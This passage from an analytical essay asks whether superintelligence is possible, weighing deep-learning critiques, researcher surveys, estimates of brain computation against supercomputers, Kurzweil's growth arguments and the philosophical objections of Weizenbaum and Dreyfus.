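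"Imaginary" is more dismissive than Bostrom's "hypothetical", but on its own it means only that no such agent exists. Some critics call superintelligence "speculative fiction", but that phrase appears in neither Burkhardt's abstract nor Pietikäinen and Silvén's chapter. Pietikäinen and Silvén do call "singularity" a sci-fi term when they describe Bostrom's preference for "intelligence explosion".

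Pietikäinen and Silvén also discount the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates, arguing that most of the strongest critics of AI are not AI researchers and may not know how hard it is to build a human-like machine. This is fair to Hawking, who was no expert on AI, but it is a poor general argument because Turing and Good gave similar warnings decades earlier. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, deep learning pioneers whom the chapter quotes on technical matters, signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Pietikäinen and Silvén suspect that the greatest danger is the use of AI to influence people's behaviour, for example through social media.

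### Four things that were supposed to be enough

According to Pietikäinen and Silvén, people who expect the singularity soon after human-level AI rely on some or all of four conditions.

- **Speed.** Computers, perhaps quantum computers, become fast enough. This made most sense when researchers saw AI as a search through combinations, as when a chess program tries out possible sequences of moves.
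- **Memory.** Computers can hold enough artificial neurons, although estimates of "enough" run from one billion to thousands of billions. Pietikäinen and Silvén add that the machine would also need senses and the ability to move, so that it could gain experience for itself.
- **Data and knowledge.** After people have put in enough, the machine starts to learn more independently. Their example is Cyc, a very long-running project to write down the rules of everyday life.
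- **Theory.** Researchers make major breakthroughs, for which they need money. The authors joke that decision-makers dislike this "give us enough money" argument.

The chapter gives some reasons for doubt, including the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov's case that useful quantum computers may never work. But it gives no argument that the conditions together would be insufficient. Silvén (2023), in a set of slides titled *Tekoälyn vaikutukset tulevaisuudessa* ("The future effects of AI"), repeats the list as an example of technology developers' illusions about what is coming soon. He asks whether any one of the conditions could be valid alone, "except of course the last".

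The book contains evidence that speed, memory and data can do a lot together, though few people would claim that any one of them is enough alone. In chapter 11, Pietikäinen and Silvén credit the recent success of machine learning largely to faster computers and to the huge data sets that the internet made available.

### Marcus's ten limits of deep learning

Most of the technical case comes from *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Deep learning is the method of training neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. In Pietikäinen and Silvén's summary, Marcus raised ten concerns about it:

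1. **It needs a lot of data.** Someone who hears that a "teen" is a person aged 13 to 19 can immediately say which friends are teens. A deep learning system could not learn from a definition like this and needed many examples.
2. **It is shallow.** "Deep" refers to the number of layers in the network, not to depth of understanding. A trained system often fails on a slightly different problem.
3. **It has no natural way to handle hierarchy.** Most language models of the time treated a sentence as a string of words, although sentences contain phrases that contain further phrases.
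4. **It struggles with open-ended inference.** For example, it could not tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary", and so could not work out who was leaving whom.
5. **It is opaque.** A network has millions or billions of parameters, and its developers can't say what each one contributes.
6. **It doesn't draw on prior knowledge.** Training examples alone are a poor way to solve a problem that requires the laws of physics.
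7. **It doesn't separate cause from correlation.** It can learn that a disease and a symptom occur together without learning which causes which.
8. **It assumes a stable world.** The rules of a board game stay the same, while those of politics and economics keep changing.
9. **It can't be fully trusted.** In one famous case, an image classifier took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
10. **It is hard to engineer with.** Developers can make a system work under limited conditions, but can't guarantee that it will work under others.

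Only some of the ten concerns bear on whether machines could surpass people. Opacity is a good reason not to let a system diagnose patients unsupervised, but it doesn't make the system less intelligent, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision from a human brain either. A machine that needed a million times as much data as a child might still end up more capable than any adult, if the data existed. Weak transfer between problems, poor causal reasoning and trouble with open-ended inference are more serious, because a machine with those faults could not do the full range of human intellectual work.

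Marcus also addressed a narrower topic than superintelligence. He concluded that deep learning needed other techniques to reach human-level AI, which implies that he thought reaching it might be possible. Pietikäinen and Silvén report this conclusion and accept that researchers can at least partly solve many of the ten problems. As they use it, the list supports the claim that deep learning *as it worked in 2018* would not be enough.

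In line with this view, they suggest that the next step is to combine neural networks, which are good at recognizing patterns, with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and concepts and are better suited to planning and reasoning. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recommended this combination in 1990, and Pietikäinen reached a similar conclusion in his 1992 inaugural lecture as a professor.

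### From missing abilities to "impossible"

Marcus's limits are followed by a list of 15 things a machine would need to have intelligence like a human's. Some are abilities that anyone could test, such as recognizing an object from one or two pictures, doing many different tasks, explaining a decision, or changing a car's route when a reindeer steps into the road. Others are inner states, including consciousness and feelings. The list also includes creativity, moral judgment, intuition, and hardware as energy-efficient as the brain.

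This describes a complete artificial human, but superintelligence as the authors define it requires much less. A machine that felt nothing and consumed as much electricity as a small town could still outthink the most talented people. As Chalmers argued, such a machine would transform the world whether or not it really thought. One of the authors' examples of intuition is thinking of someone just before that person calls. That is more likely a coincidence than an ability, since people forget the times they thought of someone who didn't call.

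Pietikäinen and Silvén add that a reliable system with all these features would be very expensive to develop and maintain. They conclude that superintelligent systems "seem impossible to implement based on current knowledge".

In 2019, it was reasonable to say that a superintelligent machine could not be built with current knowledge, since nobody could have written a credible plan for one. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that such a machine is impossible. Nobody had the knowledge to build a working aeroplane in 1890, and the Wright brothers flew one 13 years later. A perpetual motion machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, so no further research will produce one. To put superintelligence in the same class, Pietikäinen and Silvén would need to identify a law or a proof that rules it out, and they don't offer one.

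Their position is also inconsistent. In chapter 11, they write that human-like AI is "still a long way off", which implies that it may arrive eventually. In chapter 10, they write that a computer that matches the brain's full performance using the same power is far in the future, "if at all possible". Their verdict on superintelligence falls somewhere between these statements, and they soften it further with the word "seem".

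The Finnish critic Salo-Pöntinen (2023) does argue from principle, appealing to the frame problem in *Uhkakuvat voivat sumentaa tekoälykehityksen todellisuutta* ("Threat scenarios can blur the reality of AI development"), a review of a popular book on AI. An AI system in the real world will keep meeting things that nobody programmed it to handle, and it may not be able to adapt to all of them, because not everything can be put into formal terms. If this is right, more research of the same kind won't help. The argument is most persuasive against systems whose programmers write out the rules in advance. It applies less clearly to systems that learn from examples, and even Salo-Pöntinen says only that the frame problem makes general AI very doubtful.

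People also find it hard to judge what the "current knowledge" of their own time allows. Among the alternatives to ordinary deep learning, Pietikäinen and Silvén discuss capsule networks, which Hinton proposed for recognizing objects from new angles, and gcForest, a method that replaces neurons with groups of decision trees. The systems that followed were instead based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017, two years before the Finnish edition. The chapter doesn't mention it. An important part of the knowledge behind later progress was therefore already in print when Pietikäinen and Silvén wrote, though few people then saw how much it would make possible.

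### Do most researchers think it is impossible?

Pietikäinen and Silvén's boldest claim is that developing systems with general human-like intelligence is, "according to most researchers, impossible". They cite no survey to support this, and existing surveys show the opposite.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the best-known surveys in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups, including the 100 most cited authors in AI, when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040. Respondents could also answer "never". Anyone who thought such a machine impossible should have done so even for a 10% chance, but only about 1% did.

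Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts set a stricter standard in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), which reports their 2016 survey of researchers. Their definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. They asked 2,778 researchers the same question in 2023 and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

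The most recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), uses yet another definition of AGI: a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

| Survey | What the machine must do | Median or combined forecast |
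|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 50% chance by 2040 |
| AI Impacts (2016) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by about 2061 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | The same | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

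The dates are not directly comparable because they come from different people using different definitions. The 2026 figure is also conditional. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80% and half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%.

None of these dates is precise, because small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should have been close to those for every task. Instead, the combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task.

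Müller and Bostrom's survey also has a sampling problem. Only about 31% of those invited took part, and one of the groups surveyed had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. Researchers who find the subject silly may have ignored the invitation. If everyone who didn't reply thought human-level AI impossible, Pietikäinen and Silvén would be right about "most researchers", but there is no evidence for anything so extreme.

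These surveys asked researchers *when*, and treated "never" as a special answer. A questionnaire for the Swedish public in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) first asks whether AI will lead to machines that can do all types of jobs as well as humans, and then asks only people who think so for a date. A survey of AI researchers with the same design would test the book's claim more directly.

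Pietikäinen and Silvén may have meant that most researchers thought human-like intelligence impossible *with the methods of the time*. That would be far more plausible and would fit the rest of their chapter, but it isn't what they wrote. The question was open in Finland too. Kuusi and Heinonen (2020), in *Tulevaisuuspolkuja kapeasta tekoälystä vahvaan tekoälyyn* ("Future paths from narrow AI to strong AI"), reported on an international project in which experts assessed three scenarios for work and technology up to 2050.

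### What the two authors wrote later

In 2023, Pietikäinen and Silvén published a free 199-page book in Finnish whose title translates as "How will AI affect our lives in the 2050s?". It covers AI research since their earlier book and predicts changes in everyday life, work, teaching, hobbies and tourism.

ChatGPT had come out a few months before, and the book covers it in two chapters. Judging by the announcement on the University of Oulu's *How will artificial intelligence affect our lives in the 2050s?* page, it did not change the authors' general view. The announcement praises ChatGPT's ability to hold a dialogue and summarize long texts, but adds that its limitations "are easy to see" and that all current systems are weak AI, which can handle only limited kinds of problem. The authors repeat their belief that AI is an assistant to humans, "not a ruler". This belief partly expresses how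 they want people to use AI, and no list of technical limits could show that it will hold in the 2050s.

Silvén's slides from the same year are more open about what might happen. He lists insect feats that AI researchers can't yet explain. Flies with 150,000 neurons learn to dodge a swatter after the first attempt misses, ants with 250,000 neurons build organized societies, and bumblebees with about a million can learn to play football. All of them use far less energy than artificial neural networks. He asks what crucial thing researchers have failed to understand.

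The insects are a good argument against the idea that speed and memory will be enough, since engineers have had far more than a million artificial neurons for years. But they don't show that human-level AI must be far away. If a bee can learn football with so little hardware, then much better algorithms than today's must be possible, and someone who found them might suddenly be able to do a great deal with existing computers. Silvén seems to accept that such a discovery could come, since he writes on his last slide that the hope of great insights lives on.

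## Does growth in computing power bring the moment about?

Growth in computing power doesn't bring the moment about by itself. By 2020, the fastest computers had passed the best-known estimates from the 1990s of the brain's computing power, and no singularity followed. But more computing power makes capable software easier to produce, so it affects when the moment might come.

### From neurons to a date

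In the hardware argument, a forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer needs to match a human brain, then extrapolates the growth in computer speed to find the date when computers would reach that number.

The extrapolation usually relies on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Forecasters often treat this as a law about speed, or about how much computation a dollar buys. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, observed that the difference between density and speed had hardly mattered so far, because the two had grown together.

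Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by counting its signals. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons). Each synapse carries about 100 signals per second, and each signal contains about 5 bits:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Bostrom rounded his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated it as close to an upper bound. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so computers would have to double in speed about 17 times to match it. That would take until about 2015 if they doubled every 12 months, or 2024 if they doubled every 18 months. Computers would reach his lower estimate, 10¹⁴, after about six doublings, between 2004 and 2008.

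Computing power grew on this schedule. In October 2005, Bostrom added a postscript reporting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above his lower estimate. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷, above Bostrom's higher estimate.

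Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. Bostrom wrote in the same 2005 postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had never claimed that hardware would be enough. In a separate section on software, his paper made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate them. In 2008, he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

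### Why the estimates differ

Bostrom took his lower estimate from Hans Moravec, who extrapolated from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

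The step from the retina to the brain is the weakest part of this calculation. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, a tenth as much. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Carlsmith estimates that neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the retina. Scaling those figures up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain, though he considers this weak evidence.

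Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against the chess computer Deep Blue, whose special-purpose chips did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is about a thirtieth of his estimate, and he found it plausible that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check can't rule out an estimate ten times higher.

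Moravec and Bostrom made different assumptions about how much of the brain's detail a machine must copy. Moravec based his figure on efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons at a time, while Bostrom based his upper bound on a program that simulates every neuron separately.

Bostrom and Kurzweil both seem to have overestimated how often neurons fire. Carlsmith thinks they fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, whereas Bostrom assumed 100. At one signal per second, Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 1999, Kurzweil assumed 200 operations per second at each synapse because a synapse needs about five milliseconds to reset. With 100 trillion connections, this gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. But the reset time only determines a synapse's maximum rate, and its average rate can be much lower.

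Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain. He gives most weight to a calculation similar to Bostrom's. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signal per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ operations per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

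These figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough. Carlsmith compares the method to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old one. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, a cleverly programmed machine could match a person with much less computation than a brain uses.

More recent estimates still disagree. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The lower figure assumes that neurons fire 1,000 times per second, which is again closer to a maximum than to an average. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵.

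### How many brains is a supercomputer?

In March 2025, the most powerful AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use.

Colossus had about 200,000 chips, mostly Nvidia H100s. This count is consistent with the other figures, which work out to $35,000 and 1,500 watts per chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling can account for the rest. Nvidia advertises a speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in AI, but the chip can reach that speed only when it can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. Its ordinary speed is half that, or about 10¹⁵, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page also notes.

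One chip therefore performs about as many operations per second as Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, and all of Colossus performed about 2 × 10²⁰. The table shows how many brains that would equal under different estimates of the brain's computing power.

| Operations per second for one brain | Source of the estimate | Brains matched by Colossus | Power per brain | Compared with the brain's 20 W |
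|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end | 20 million | 15 W | 0.75 times |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2 million | 150 W | 7.5 times |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, best guess | 200,000 | 1,500 W | 75 times |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom; Carlsmith, high end | 2,000 | 150,000 W | 7,500 times |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 0.2 | 1.5 billion W | 75 million times |

These are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. Memory, or the time it takes to move data between chips, might also limit a program that did a brain's work. Even at a tenth of its peak speed, though, Colossus would have the computing power of 200 brains by Bostrom's estimate.

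The highest of the 2025 estimates, 6.24 × 10¹⁸, is for double-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs much more slowly than lower-precision arithmetic. By that estimate, 200,000 H100s would still match about two brains. Colossus falls short of a single brain only if the true requirement is well above about 10¹⁹, which Carlsmith thinks is unlikely.

If the singularity were the moment when computers matched the brain's raw computing power, it would almost certainly have happened already. Burkhardt's computational definition avoids this result only because it also mentions algorithms. Algorithms, or software more generally, must therefore account for most of the difference between a fast computer and an intelligent one.

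### The energy objection

Pietikäinen and Silvén instead compare power consumption in *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, used 20,000 watts for one very limited task. They give no source for the Watson figure, but their objection would be much the same if the figure were several times too high or too low.

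The electricity for a brain's worth of computation may not cost very much. On Carlsmith's best guess of how much computation a brain performs, Colossus used 1,500 watts per brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 15 cents an hour. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, a hundred times that guess, the electricity costs $15 an hour. That would be expensive for a machine that did unskilled work, but cheap for one that could replace an engineer.

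Energy limits how many such machines anyone could run, so the size of the efficiency gap between AI hardware and the brain still matters. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts AI hardware at about 10¹² operations per joule and the brain at between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵, which makes the brain 50 to 5,000 times as efficient. *More than MACs* (2025) counts only the signals that cross synapses and gets a much lower figure for the brain, 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems it surveys fall below that range.

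The gap is shrinking, and *More than MACs* suggests that it may disappear over the next decade. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading machines became 1.34 times as efficient each year. At that rate, closing a 75-fold gap would take about 15 years, and closing a 7,500-fold gap would take about 30. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* leaves open whether engineers will get that far.

### The law of accelerating returns

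Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns extends Moore's law back to the first living things and to technology in general. He does not think that progress depends on any one kind of chip. In his account, each stage of evolution creates tools that speed up the next. Language, writing and computers, for instance, all made it easier to discover more.

In a 2001 essay, he gave a simple model for computing. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself:

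d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*kt*)

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate rises and the curve becomes "double exponential".

Even this curve never reaches infinity, but a small change to the model produces one that does. Suppose faster computers are more useful to people who already know more, so knowledge grows in proportion to *V* times *W*. Then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*², and *W* = *W*₀/(1 − *kW*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kW*₀). Nobody can measure "the world's knowledge" precisely enough to choose between these assumptions, so the model illustrates Kurzweil's view more than it supports it.

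Douglas Hofstadter objects that an exponential trend in technology is not a law like those of physics, and that exponential curves have no "knee", a point where the curve turns sharply upwards. If something doubles every year, a 20-year graph of it looks flat at first and seems to take off in the last few years. On a 40-year graph, the curve seems to take off near the end of the 40 years, and the earlier bend looks flat. The knee's position depends on the graph's scale, so it can't mark a special moment in history.

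The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the beginning of an S-curve for an exponential. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling, as the number of households with a telephone did. A standard (logistic) S-curve that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is that same percentage below the matching exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the gap is only 1%, which is too small to notice in most historical data.

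Kurzweil replies that when one technology approaches its ceiling, another takes over. This has been true of computing so far, as engineers went from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers warned that chips were near their limits. The industry solved the problems with methods that already existed in research laboratories. This history is a good reason not to trust every announcement that Moore's law is ending, but it doesn't guarantee that another replacement will always be ready.

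Moore's law is a poor reason to expect the same growth in other fields. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, points out that it has worked partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep up with it. He gives the example of chips that can test a drop of blood for more and more substances. Enthusiasts expected them to transform medical diagnosis, but doctors already had more measurements than they could use, and better diagnosis would require advances in pathology and physiology.

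Nordmann also doubts that technology as a whole is accelerating. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress, most of it in computing. Modis argued in 2021 that the previous 20 years had produced no milestone as important as the transistor or the Internet, although the exponential trend predicted five. Such counts are uncertain, since ChatGPT appeared the next year and people may need decades to recognize a milestone.

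### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart plots major events, from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step represents a tenfold change. The points fall close to a straight line, which suggests that major events are arriving faster and faster.

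The writer Kevin Kelly objects that such a chart always places the singularity near the present. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million years ago, and so on. The gap after each event is then 90% of the time between that event and today, so the points form a straight line. The same kind of list made in 1900 would produce the same line, with the singularity around 1900.

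The biologist PZ Myers adds that Kurzweil chose many of the early events arbitrarily. In reply, Kurzweil plotted events from 15 other sources and found that they also fell on a straight line. This rebuts the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but not Kelly's objection, because all the sources come from people who live in roughly the same period and know much more about the recent past than the distant past. They would tend to list more events from the recent past even if the pace of change had been constant.

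Charts of computing power are more reliable because they plot something measurable. Moravec's chart of the computing power that $1,000 could buy shows a thousandfold increase from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold increase from 1940 to 1980. The average doubling time therefore fell from about four years to two. He thought it had shortened to about 12 months by the late 1990s.

### Growth by spending

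The leading AI supercomputers have grown even faster than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Most of this growth came from higher spending, as hardware costs rose by a factor of 1.9 a year. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.9), doubling about every two and a half years.

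With this slower growth in value for money, computing has not become as affordable as Kurzweil predicted. In 1999, he forecast that computing power equal to a human brain's would cost $4,000 by 2019. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100, an Nvidia chip that performed up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, cost about $10,000 in 2020. Reaching Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, would have taken 200 of them, costing $2 million. Moravec came closer when he forecast that machines costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s. At Colossus's prices, that much computing power cost about $3,500 in 2025.

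Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. If the trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* considers the chips and the money feasible but expects power to be a constraint, which companies might ease by spreading one training run over several sites. If the cost kept rising at the same rate, a single supercomputer in about 2040 would cost roughly as much as the world now produces in a year.

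Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware, because they reduce the computation a task requires. ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, needed about 10¹⁰ operations per image. EfficientNet-B2, a somewhat more accurate one from 2019, needed about 10⁹. If other tasks follow the same pattern, no fixed amount of computing power marks the point at which machines match people.

### Turning computation into software

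Computing power can also help produce the software. Carlsmith notes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Training takes much more computation than running the finished program. Training ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times as many as classifying one image. A computer fast enough to run a human-level program may therefore be far too slow to train one.

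Moravec believed that computing power determined the pace of AI research, and he saw an early example in programs that read printed text. At the end of the 1980s, when computers performed about 10 million instructions per second, programmers had to write the rules for recognizing parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The later success of deep learning supports his view to some extent.

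The amount of computation needed to train a human-level program is less clear. By age 30, a person has lived for about a billion seconds, so on Carlsmith's best guess, their brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. Colossus could perform that many in under an hour and a half at its peak speed. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, Colossus would need about six days. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and learns from a world that responds to what the child does. A developer with the same computation would still have to find a suitable starting design and the right data to train it on.

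## Can human intelligence be reproduced in silicon?

No argument so far shows that silicon can't reproduce human intelligence, if that means doing what intelligent people do. Some arguments give better reasons to doubt that such a machine would understand anything or be conscious, but a machine could surpass people without understanding or consciousness.

### Performance and understanding

Burkhardt's assumption that human intelligence reduces to computing is close to *computationalism*, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program could think regardless of the hardware it runs on. But machines could surpass people even if computationalism is false. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies better than any human, though hardly anyone believes it understands numbers.

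The singularity depends on what machines can do. I. J. Good's loop, for example, requires a machine that can design better machines, whether or not it understands what it is doing. An argument that machines can't have minds therefore doesn't rule out the singularity, though it matters for other questions, such as whether people would have moral obligations to the machines.

### The case for machine intelligence

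Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI will be possible. The first relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers calls the brain a machine in the sense that it is a system of parts that interact according to laws, which is how biologists see every other organ. He supports the second premise by claiming that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. In practice, emulation has been very hard. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all the connections between them, but as of 2023 they still couldn't model the worm's behaviour (anonymous reader, *Your Book Review*, Astral Codex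 Ten, 2023). A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, so missing measurements, rather than a limit on computers, may explain the failure.

Brain emulation by itself would only produce a machine as intelligent as a person. Chalmers points out that making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. To build a machine that surpasses human intelligence, engineers would have to run the copy faster, combine many copies, modify them, or use what they had learned to build a different system.

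Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Critics can reply that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. People can only ask how intelligence arose on a planet where it did, so their existence doesn't show that evolution usually produces it. This is a good reason not to infer that the search for machine intelligence will be quick, but even a lucky success shows that matter can support intelligence. A greater weakness of the argument from evolution is that evolution worked with living cells, so its success doesn't show that silicon would also work.

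In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections, including Ada Lovelace's 1843 claim that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that instead of programming an adult mind, people might program something like a child's mind and teach it.

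### Weizenbaum's two claims

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped it would lead to automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he made two claims that readers often confuse.

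One argument against reproducing human intelligence in silicon is that a computer can't grasp some of what people understand. Much of what people understand about each other comes from having a human body, growing up in a family and knowing that they will die, and a computer doesn't have such a life.

This may be true of understanding, but it is less convincing about performance. A male obstetrician can become an expert on childbirth by learning from other people's experience. A machine might likewise learn to respond well to grief from what grieving people have written.

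Weizenbaum also argued that people shouldn't give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if computers could perform them, because the tasks require one human being's respect for another. Progress in AI can't refute this claim, since it is about what people should do rather than what machines can do. But the claim can't prevent the singularity unless people act on it.

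The passage that Burkhardt quotes combines the two claims. Weizenbaum writes that a line between human and machine intelligence "must be drawn". Otherwise, he says, the advocates of "computerized psychotherapy" may be announcing an age that sees people as clockwork. He could mean that the line exists and people must find it, or that people must choose to draw it. The passage is an objection to the possibility of machine intelligence only on the first reading.

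### Dreyfus and the rules nobody can write

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus studied the programs of the 1960s and concluded in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that their designers were attempting something impossible. His main argument was roughly this:

1. A computer can act intelligently only if programmers write down the knowledge it needs as explicit facts and rules.
2. People can't write down much of the knowledge that human intelligence depends on, including intuition, bodily skills and a sense of what matters in a situation.
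3. Therefore, computers can't have human intelligence.

The second premise is plausible. People learn how close to stand to a stranger by growing up in a culture, but few could state the rules. Applying rules also takes judgment. A driver told to "keep a safe distance" must still judge what distance is safe in fog, and a special rule for fog would need a further rule about how thick the fog must be.

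Turing had answered a version of this objection in 1950. He distinguished the rules of conduct that people consciously follow from the laws of nature that describe how their bodies work. Even if people have no complete set of rules of conduct, laws of nature may still govern their behavior, and a computer might reproduce those laws. Dreyfus could accept this, since, as Chalmers notes, Dreyfus objected to seeing the brain as a system that follows rules about symbols but allowed that it might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units.

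Since then, the first premise has become false. Nobody wrote down rules of irony for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers trained them to predict text, adjusting billions of numbers to improve the predictions. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about the method of his time but wrong to conclude that no computer could acquire such knowledge.

In a new edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Hubert Dreyfus extended the argument to neural networks. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and people tend to pick out the same ones because they have similar bodies, needs and interests. A network without these might generalize in ways that seem bizarre to people.

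This argument applies to language models, but their training data provides a partial answer. People with bodies and needs wrote the text, so human interests affect which patterns appear in it. How far that can replace a body is still an open question. Lacking a body should matter less for writing a contract than for nursing a patient, where much of the skill may never have been put into words.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

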